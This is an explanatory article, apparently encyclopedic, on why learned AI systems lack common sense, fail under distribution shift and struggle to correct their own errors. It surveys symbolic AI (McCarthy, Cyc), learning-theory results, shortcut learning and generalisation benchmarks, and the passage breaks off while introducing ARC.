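# Failures of Common Sense and Self-Correction in AI Systems

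## Common sense, distribution shift and self-correction explained

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn their behaviour from examples, whereas older programs followed rules written by programmers. Critics say that these learning systems lack common sense, judge rigidly by the patterns in their data, and are poor at finding and correcting their own mistakes. Common sense here means the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that people use without prompting, and the ability to apply it to new situations. Researchers first made all three complaints about earlier programs that did not learn.

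Take an imaginary navigation program that has learned from ten thousand past journeys in one town which route is fastest at each hour. In all those journeys the quick way to the station led over the river bridge. One morning engineers close the bridge for repairs. The driver types in the news, the program still recommends the bridge, and when the car stands at the barrier the program works out the route afresh and recommends the bridge again. (Real navigation software holds a map and receives notices of closures, so it does better than this.)

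The program failed in three separate ways. The morning was unlike any in its records, and its performance fell. It also had no usable model of the situation. It associated the label "bridge" with short journeys, but not with a structure that must be open before a car can cross it. At the barrier, it neither detected its error nor replaced the route.

The lack of a world model could cause all of these failures. A world model is an internal representation of a situation's state and how it changes, which a system can use to answer questions other than the one it was trained on. Without one, a system has little to check an answer against. It can only compare "take the bridge" with the same associations that produced that answer, so the check will confirm it.

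But each failure can also occur alone. A British driver in France knows which side the traffic keeps to, still looks the wrong way at the first crossing, and notices at once. The driver's model and self-correction are both intact, and only the unfamiliar setting caused the error. A program with no model of roads could get round the closed bridge by trying the next route on a list whenever the car stopped moving. Another program might have a perfect map, make a mistake in computing one route, and never check the result. Calling all of these "no common sense" conflates claims that need different evidence.

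### Writing common sense down

The first plan for giving a machine common sense was to state it in logic. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed the advice taker, a program that users would improve by telling it things, without rewriting its code. McCarthy and Minsky's report on the work at MIT described a system that people could instruct in declarative as well as imperative sentences. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it deduces on its own a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. In his example, the program would be given premises such as "I am at my desk", "the desk is at home", "the car is at home" and "I want to be at the airport", plus general rules about walking and driving. It was then to deduce that the first action was to walk to the car.

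When McCarthy presented the idea at a symposium in England in November 1958, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that the example left out the hard part. A machine with millions of facts in memory would first have to pick out the few that matter for the question. He also objected that nothing in the premises ruled out that calling a taxi might be cheaper. McCarthy replied that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that the model could easily grow once researchers had solved them.

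One such difficulty appeared in an example only slightly larger than the airport trip. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program to prove that a person can talk to a friend by looking up the friend's number and dialling it. They described the world as a series of situations, each the result of an action in the one before. In the first situation, s₀, the caller has a telephone and a phone book, and the friend is at home. Under one rule, looking up the number leads to the next situation, s₁, in which the caller knows it. Under another, dialling leads to a conversation if the caller has a telephone and the friend is at home.

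The proof fails because the dialling takes place in s₁, while the premises place the telephone in the caller's hands and the friend at home only in s₀. No rule states that looking up a number leaves telephones and friends where they were. McCarthy and Hayes added that statement by hand, but with *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, a programmer might need *mn* such statements, or 500 for a toy world of ten actions and fifty facts. They named this the frame problem. One remedy they suggested was to list only what an action changes and presume that everything else stays the same.

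That presumption needs an open-ended list of exceptions. The page may be missing from the phone book, the caller may be blind, the line may be down, or the friend may have just fallen ill. McCarthy and Hayes proposed an operator meaning "normally", so that a conclusion would stand until a contrary fact appeared, but they warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless. "Common sense" refers largely to people's ability to reason this way without effort.

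By the early 1980s the same weakness had appeared in expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules from specialists in a narrow field. McCarthy (1996) gives the example of MYCIN, which recommended treatment for bacterial infections. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, the program prescribed two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of the disease long before the course was over. MYCIN had no model of a patient who has to survive the treatment, and it could not detect that cholera was outside its competence. MYCIN did not learn from data, so learning cannot be the only cause of this weakness.

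Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, took up this diagnosis, quoting McCarthy's 1983 verdict that expert systems were "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually unable to recognise their own limitations. To fix this, they planned to spend about ten years at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, writing into one knowledge base both the contents of an encyclopedia and everything its writers had assumed a reader would already know. They took an example from McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To connect the two sentences, a reader needs to know that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. The reader also needs more general knowledge, such as that people must be alive to learn of an event and that the deaths of famous people become widely known.

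The plan included a testable prediction. In the autumn of 1985, each new article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, but Lenat and colleagues guessed that the rate would settle at about one entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand. Ten years later, Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* a person-century of work, roughly 100,000 general concepts and about a million hand-made axioms. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) reported that Cyc was at last ready for commercial use. Its facts included that an apple falls when you let go of it and is not bigger than a person. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) put the totals at tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years. These totals measure effort but don't show whether the need for new entries fell as predicted.

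Cyc could reason from the knowledge it held. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines that assumption with six rules of thumb, including that people love their children and that a loved one's achievement makes a person happy. After about six steps it reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption and concludes that the person is smiling. These steps also explain the answer. Because each rule holds only by default, the result is a strong argument but not a proof.

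Cyc's general theorem prover, which could in principle reason from any of Cyc's assertions to any other, was too slow. After it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, the team switched it off around 2013. Cyc relied instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one type of problem. This partly supports Bar-Hillel. The facts could be put into memory, though slowly, but finding the relevant ones by general deduction never became practical.

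Outsiders have judged the project harshly. Liu's critical essay *Cyc* puts the cost at 200 million dollars and finds no evidence of general intelligence, a lack that the company's secrecy made worse. According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat had expected the hand-written knowledge base to enable the system to read texts and run experiments for itself, but it never reached that stage. Lenat and Marcus's account differs from Liu's less than the tone suggests, since they describe what the system contained and Liu asks what it achieved, on which there is little public evidence. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), by Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, a group of 32, reports that the goal of a comprehensive resource in the spirit of Cyc persists.

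### Learning from examples instead

McCarthy and Hayes had also considered simulating natural selection to evolve intelligent programs. They thought this might succeed, but considered it dangerous because nobody would have to understand how the programs worked. Today's systems are made differently but share the feature that worried them, since nobody writes the knowledge in.

A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, its parameters, of which a large network has billions. Training starts from examples, each a pair of an input *x* and a wanted output *y*. The network computes its own output f(*x*; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters together, and a loss function ℓ measures how far that output lies from *y*. The training procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over the *N* examples,

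L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

and repeats this many thousands of times. No one specifies which features of the input matter. Whatever lowers the average stays.

The average is taken over the examples supplied, so a rare kind of case has little effect on it and an absent kind has none. The training distribution is the range of cases the training data came from, along with how often each kind occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it now handles. The difference can be a new kind of case, such as a closed bridge, or a change in proportions, as when a program that learned mostly from daytime journeys is used by a night-taxi firm.

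The model may also learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. For example, "over the bridge" predicts a fast journey while the bridge is open, but the journey is fast because the road is short and passable. Further test cases from the same distribution cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works on them. The formula also returns an output for any input, and L(θ) does not reward the response "these data do not cover this case" unless the trainers include such responses in the examples.

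Rigid data-based judgement here means applying a learned association without checking whether the data apply to the present case. The fault lies in skipping that check, not in judging by past cases, since the bridge was the right answer on every other morning. A system that made the check might decline to answer, ask for more information, or state a lower confidence. Stating a lower confidence helps only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

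Most of the current dispute concerns language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next fragment of a passage of text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Its training distribution includes a great deal of what people have published, so it is hard to establish that a question is unfamiliar. Even a question that an experimenter thinks is new may have near copies in the data. A problem can also be unfamiliar when its topic is familiar, because the answer may depend on a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that determines which action can achieve the goal. For example, when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to clean their car, the hidden constraint is that the car has to be there.

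A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers, so it can try an approach, find a fault in it and start again. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal through a series of actions and sees the result of each. For example, it may run a command, read the error message and use it to choose the next command. The same network can serve in all these roles, so a finding about its one-line answers may not hold when it can write out its working or use a computer.

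### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Self-correction means detecting, locating and repairing an error in one's own output. Suppose a language model adds 18, 27 and 36, and writes 45 as the subtotal and 71 as the total. It detects the error if it recognizes that 71 is wrong, or probably wrong. It locates the error if it finds that the subtotal was right and the last addition dropped a ten. It repairs the error if it changes 71 to 81 and leaves the subtotal alone. A bookkeeper who sees that the accounts don't balance, but not where the mistake is, has detected an error without locating it. A system can also raise a false alarm and "repair" an answer that was right.

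In intrinsic self-correction, a model tries to correct its answer using only its own judgement. External feedback is information about an error from outside the model, such as a failed software test, a tool's output or a person's remark. Feedback varies in how much it leaves the model to do. After the remark "Your total is wrong", the model no longer has to detect the error. A failed test that identifies a line of code also helps the model locate it. If a model corrects its answer after being told it is wrong, the result therefore doesn't show whether it would have detected the error alone.

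Cyc divided the work in a similar way. When a person entered a new assertion, one of Cyc's tools showed them any existing knowledge that appeared to contradict it. The person then worked out what was wrong, often by limiting each statement to the years or circumstances in which it held. Lenat and Marcus suggested, without experimental evidence, extending this arrangement to language models so that each kind of system could be used to check the other. A user would distrust a language model's prediction if no logical argument supported it, and a logical deduction if human writing contained almost no instance of it.

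It is not obvious whether intrinsic self-correction can work at all. The same network writes and reviews the answer, with the same parameters and the same gaps, which is a reason for pessimism. But checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding one. Few people can say offhand which two numbers multiply to 8,633, yet anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 and 97 do, and a model that proposed a wrong pair could discover the error in the same way, without outside help. The closed bridge example has no such easy check, because to see that the route fails, a system has to represent the fact that a car can't cross a closed bridge.

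## What learning theory says about unfamiliar cases

Suppose the navigation program uses three yes-or-no facts about a morning: whether it is rush hour, whether it is raining and whether the bridge is open. That makes eight kinds of morning. The ten thousand recorded journeys cover all four kinds with the bridge open and none of the four with it closed. A complete rule assigns "bridge" or "detour" to each of the eight kinds. A rule that matches the records on the four open-bridge kinds can still assign either one to each of the closed-bridge kinds, so 2⁴ = 16 different rules fit the records perfectly. Another million open-bridge journeys would not eliminate any of them. For any one kind of closed-bridge morning, eight of the sixteen rules assign "bridge".

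Good results on held-back data justify some confidence, but only about mornings like the recorded ones. If an engineer tests the program on 10,000 further journeys picked at random from the same distribution, there is at least a 95% chance that the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy on that distribution. This guarantee covers only average accuracy. If the bridge is closed on one morning in a thousand, the program can fail on every such morning and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

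### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) scored learning algorithms only on inputs absent from their training data, counting each answer as right or wrong. The true rule linking inputs to right answers is called the target. Loosely stated, he proved that for any two algorithms A and B, there are as many targets on which A makes fewer of these errors as targets on which B does.

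Cross-validation is the common practice of testing several learning methods on held-back data and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert's "anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most errors. Averaged over all possible targets, neither practice has an advantage.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that if every target is equally likely and there are *k* possible answers, any algorithm's expected error on unseen inputs is (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever its training data. With two possible answers, the expected error is one half, the same as tossing a coin.

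The no free lunch theorem depends on giving all targets equal weight, which describes a world where the right answer for a wet morning carries no information about the right answer for a dry one. The real world has regularities, so the theorem does not show that learning fails in it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) puts the point in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given set of data. Nearly all possible data have close to the maximum complexity, so a preference for simple rules does not help with them, but it is enough for learning if the targets people care about are simple.

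Whether one algorithm can beat another also depends on how errors are scored. Wolpert showed that under quadratic loss, which penalizes larger errors disproportionately, some algorithms beat others without any assumption about the target. For example, guessing the middle of the range avoids the largest errors.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the assumption that learning algorithms take in only data, since many standard ones also require a model, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. It is reasonable to expect such an algorithm to do as well as possible relative to that model. But *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) points out that no model is good in every learning situation, so someone still has to choose one that suits the world.

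A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead it to one rule rather than another that fits the same data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, describe it by its effect, as the functions an algorithm tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data, and they base a test for world models on this description. Nobody explicitly writes down a neural network's inductive bias. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, attribute it to the network's architecture, its training data, its loss function and the procedure that adjusts its parameters.

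A small experiment shows how a network's architecture affects what it learns. Researchers trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger, so shape, size and position each separated the two classes. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

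### How a shortcut wins

In those pictures, position and shape were equally good cues. Sometimes a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended cue does, and then training to reduce error selects the shortcut.

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the background alone identifies the animal 95% of the time. Shape alone identifies it 90% of the time, because some animals are half hidden or face the camera. A learner that picks the better single cue therefore picks the background. If the pairing is then reversed, the background identifies the right animal only 5% of the time, while shape still identifies it 90% of the time.

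If the two cues' errors are independent, using both is no more accurate than using the background alone. The learner only has to choose between the cues when they conflict. In training, the background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of all photographs, and the reverse holds in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, so the best policy is always to follow the background.

The learner can also compute its confidence, which is 68% when the cues conflict and 99% when they agree. These figures are perfectly calibrated on the training distribution. After the reversal, the cues agree in only 14% of photographs, and the learner still reports 99% confidence in those, even though both cues are wrong in two thirds of them.

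The background rule is correct on the fraction *q* of training photographs that have the usual pairing, so it remains the better single cue until more than one photograph in ten has the unusual pairing.

Real image classifiers have behaved much like this. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that failed to recognise cows on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The researchers found that larger data sets rarely removed the opportunities for such shortcuts. Animals also take shortcuts. In one maze experiment, rats that seemed to distinguish colours were smelling the paint.

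### Equally accurate models that come apart

The background rule is the better one on the training distribution, so every competent training run would learn it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied failures that differ from one run to the next. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same accuracy on the training distribution. Some of these models may work on other cases and some may not. The procedure cannot select for the ones that do, so which model it returns depends on arbitrary details.

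One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and *D*, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 a day. The values β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 fit this, and so do β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. With the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, under 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues changed only the value of *D* from which the fitting started, the forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

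They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-back ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copy would do better on the pixelated ones. Two copies typically disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet photographs, but on 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

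A larger classifier that was first trained on a much larger dataset scored far better on the pixelated photographs, at 55.5%. But its copies' scores still varied several times as much on those photographs as on ordinary ones, so scale raised the average without removing the ambiguity.

The same pattern appeared in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease. Two copies had nearly the same calibration on the four camera types in their training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth. The team also produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that rated the similarity of sentences about equally well. The correlation between these versions' gender-occupation associations and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

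These models all date from 2020 or earlier, but the cause is general. A model with more parameters than training examples is underspecified from the start. When training is merely underspecified, the remedy, a better inductive bias, need not reduce accuracy on the training distribution. In the cow example, by contrast, switching to the shape rule reduces it by five points.

### A limit on the error after a shift

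A shift does not always do this much harm. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked under what conditions a classifier that learned from one distribution, the source S, will do well on another, the target distribution T. For problems with two possible answers, they proved a limit that applies to every rule *h* in the set *H* of rules the learner can represent:

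εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d*(S, T) + λ

The left side, εₜ(*h*), is the rule's error rate on the new distribution, and εₛ(*h*) is its error rate on the old one.

The term ½*d*(S, T) measures how different the two distributions are in ways this learner's rules can detect. Any two rules in *H* disagree with each other at some rate on S and at some rate on T. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of rules, is ½*d*(S, T).

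The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in *H* achieves. It is small if one rule would work well on both the source and the target.

The proof compares *h* with that best joint rule. On the new distribution, *h* can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½*d*(S, T) higher than on the old distribution, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and ½*d*(S, T) gives the limit.

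Suppose the learner in the cow example can represent only the background rule and the shape rule. If their errors are independent, the two rules disagree on 14% of the training photographs and 86% of the reversed ones, so ½*d*(S, T) is 0.72. The shape rule has an error rate of 0.10 on both sets, so λ is 0.20. The limit for the background rule is 0.05 + 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.97, just above its actual error rate of 0.95. The limit for the shape rule is 1.02, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The shape rule's actual error rate is only 0.10, so a high limit means that a rule could have a high error rate, not that it will.

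The terms also differ in how easy they are to measure. Labelled examples from the old distribution give εₛ(*h*), and unlabelled examples from both distributions are enough to estimate *d*(S, T). Estimating λ requires labelled examples from the new distribution, which are usually missing. λ can be large even when the inputs look exactly the same. For example, a photograph of an empty road might come from Kent or Normandy, but a pedestrian should look right first in Kent and left first in Normandy. Any rule that uses only the photograph and is right in one place is wrong in the other, so λ is 1 even though *d*(S, T) is zero.

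Large neural networks can represent so many rules that, when two distributions clearly differ, some pair of rules will nearly always agree on one distribution and disagree on the other. This pushes ½*d*(S, T) towards 1 and makes the limit useless.

### What a system must know if it does generalise

Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent that decides well under a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict what would happen if someone changed one of them.

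A case with one variable illustrates the proof. A driver takes the detour whenever the bridge is more likely to be closed than open. An observer, who doesn't know how often the bridge is closed, announces that officials will close it on a random fraction *q* of mornings, whatever else happens. The observer then raises *q* until the driver switches to the detour. If the driver switches at *q* = 0.375, the observer can solve *q* + (1 − *q*)*p* = 0.5 to find that the bridge is ordinarily closed with probability *p* = 0.2. A driver who reliably switches at the right point must already represent that probability in some form. Richens and Everitt apply such changes to every variable, and the pattern of switches also shows which variables influence which.

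The assumptions are strong. The agent must do well under every change to an individual variable and every random mixture of such changes. Its decisions must not affect the environment, just as a classifier's labels do not affect the photographs. Some of the changes must alter which decision is best. The agent must also know what has changed. Knowing this makes the task easier, so an agent that copes with unannounced changes needs at least as much knowledge.

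If the decisions are perfect, the observer can recover the exact causal model in almost all such environments. If they fall slightly short, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Frequencies in past records do not generally provide this knowledge, because the same frequencies can fit either causal direction.

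Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned from changed environments to new goals. Their environment has a finite number of states. An action in one state leads to another with a fixed probability *P*, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state and does not act at random. It can pursue any goal made of up to *n* sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate each *P* with an error of at most

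√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with unknown probability *P*. The observer gives the agent a goal that it meets if it presses a red button and the gate then opens at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or if it presses a green button and the gate then opens more than *k* times. The agent's choice of button shows which outcome is more likely, and the value of *k* at which the choice changes is close to 100*P*.

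With *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 0.105 when *P* is 0.5. When *P* is 0.01, it allows an error of 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without learning that a one-in-a-hundred event, such as a bridge closure, ever happens. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model.

They tested agents in a simulated world of 20 states and five actions. These agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, see only part of the state, or have a narrower range of goals,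 though the recovered model is less accurate for agents that act at random.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the meaning of "world model" still varies across the field. Richens and colleagues use the term for approximate transition probabilities that an observer can calculate from what the agent does. They do not claim that the agent plans with these probabilities, and it may be unable to use them to check its own answers. Knowledge that lets an agent achieve new goals may also be insufficient when the environment changes. An agent can achieve every goal in a familiar world without knowing which of two variables that change together influences the other, but it needs to know this once someone intervenes on one of them.

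### From the theorems to an actual system

None of this conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem. Richens and his co-authors prove what follows if an agent generalises, but leave open whether any particular training method will produce such an agent. A developer cannot use these formulas to calculate how a language model will handle unfamiliar requests. Calculating the limit of Ben-David and colleagues requires a sample of those requests and, for λ, the right answers to them. The theorems about agents apply only to agents that are competent across a whole class of shifts or goals, and any test covers only some of them.

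Failures are somewhat easier to interpret than successes. An agent that does badly under one shift lacks the general competence that the theorems assume for any class of shifts that includes that one. It may still have an accurate world model, because, as Richens and colleagues note, an agent can know its environment and still plan badly. A success is most informative when the test can distinguish between two explanations for it. For example, a classifier that still recognises cows after the backgrounds are reversed is not relying on the background, though it may be relying on some other shortcut.

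## Tests that move away from the training data

Researchers often test a model by keeping the task the same, changing the cases and measuring how far the score falls, as with the reversed backgrounds in the cow photographs. If a model gets 90% of the familiar cases right and 60% of the changed ones, its score has fallen by 30 percentage points.

A fall in score on the changed cases measures a failure to generalise only if those cases are no harder in themselves. Researchers check this by giving the cases to people or by adding control questions. The model must also not have trained on the changed cases. Test contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. The score then partly measures memory, so it overestimates how well the model would handle something new.

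### Familiar objects in unfamiliar photographs

Most ImageNet photographs come from the web, where chairs usually appear upright and in the rooms where people expect them. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet to remove such regularities. They paid people to photograph objects at home and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The 50,000 photographs show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, the leading classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ObjectNet's licence forbids training on it.

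Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by damaging ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and pixelation, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, an image classifier, gets about 76% of the clean photographs right and about 39% of the damaged ones.

Later models lose much less accuracy on these tests. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. It matched an older classifier, ResNet-101, on ImageNet at 76.2%, but scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, where ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. A year later, Google's CoCa reached 86.3% on ImageNet and 82.7% on ObjectNet, a gap of under four points. For ImageNet-C, researchers usually count errors relative to AlexNet, a 2012 network whose error they set at 100. On this scale, ResNet-50 scores 77 and DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, scores 28.

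Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated what produced CLIP's gain. Training on captions instead of labels made little difference when the photographs stayed the same. Most of the improvement came from the variety of the photographs. CLIP's 400 million training images include many chairs in unusual positions, so ObjectNet differed less from CLIP's training data than from ResNet-101's.

### School mathematics with an idle clause

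GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. The numbers stayed close to their original range so the arithmetic would not get much harder. Another set added a clause that looks relevant but does not affect the answer.

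In one item from that set, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. In the added clause, five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, both subtracted the five and answered 185.

The scores below, from Mirzadeh and colleagues, are percentages of correct answers.

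| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Idle clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the stronger models' scores. The larger drops among weaker models are open to dispute, because chance alone can easily move a score of 87% on 100 questions by three points. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that these drops are not statistically significant under a different test, which also treats the original questions as a sample.

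The drops in accuracy after an irrelevant clause is added are far too large for that objection to apply, but it is less clear what they show. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a pupil might also assume that small kiwis don't count. That doesn't explain other errors. One question listed the prices of some school supplies, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. The correct answer is $291, but the reasoning model o1-preview took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90.

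Mirzadeh and colleagues also placed eight solved versions of the same question, without the idle clause, before the test question. Several models did no better, although some of the weaker ones improved a great deal. The team hypothesizes that language models reproduce steps of reasoning from their training data rather than reasoning logically. Adding an idle clause tests this better than changing the numbers does. Remembered steps work equally well with any numbers, but a model that matches each statement to a familiar operation will tend to find one for the idle clause too. However, o1-preview answered more than three quarters of the questions with an idle clause correctly, so it can't always be doing this.

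### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used an even simpler problem. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too, so he has seven. In a variant with four brothers and two sisters, the answer is three.

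Each model answered each version at least 30 times. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 was right nearly every time with one pair of numbers and wrong nearly every time with another. On average across the versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

Control questions showed that the models had the separate skills the problem requires. One control kept the sentence about Alice but asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original problem. Models that failed nearly every version of the original did well on the control, so they could read the sentence, count Alice as a girl and add one. They did not reliably combine these steps when the question was about Alice's brother.

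The first version of *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) claimed a "complete reasoning breakdown" in the leading models. The later title refers only to deficits in generalisation, which fits the results better because GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus sometimes reasoned correctly from beginning to end.

Reasoning models did better, but unevenly. Nezhurina and colleagues replaced the brothers and sisters with male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59%, o1-mini 53%, and s1.1-32B, a smaller open model, 70%. Another model of the same size, DS-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, solved 94% of a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems but only 0.3% of the problems about friends. Across this version and two harder ones, o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70%, and their scores varied little when the numbers in the problems changed. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores don't show how the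 frontier models of late 2026 would perform.

The scores of o1-preview and o3-mini might also reflect contamination, which Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out for models with secret training data. They had already found a suspicious pattern in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a month after the Alice problem became public. It solved the published problem almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice, but did badly on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob.

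To see whether leaked questions could produce this pattern, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the published problem. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions. It also solved the version with Bob alone but still failed the one with both children. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. Anthropic had only a month in which to train on the new problem, though similar riddles about siblings were already in circulation.

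### Working written out by very small models

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by choosing all of a model's training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters to test whether written-out reasoning still works on cases that differ from that data.

The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, so ROAD becomes EBNQ. The other moves the last letter to the front, so ROAD becomes DROA. Each training example applied two operations in succession and included the string produced by the first, like a very short version of a reasoning model's written reasoning.

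The models were right every time on the combinations they had trained on. When they trained on three of the four ordered pairs of the two operations and were tested on the fourth, they were right about once in 10,000 attempts, although they had practised both operations. They also failed on strings one letter longer or shorter than those in training. In some tests they wrote out the wrong steps but still reached the right answer, because the two operations give the same final string in either order. A small amount of further training on the new kind of case restored their accuracy.

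These results show that a model can write out its steps without having learned to combine them in new ways. It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. Training on only three pairs of operations does little to teach a network that operations combine freely. Large models are trained on much of the web, which contains a great many combinations of steps, so they may have learned a more general method. Finding out would require tests on the large models themselves.

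### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Outsiders cannot control what a frontier model is trained on, but they can write new questions and keep them secret. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), a set of puzzles, no two of them alike. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

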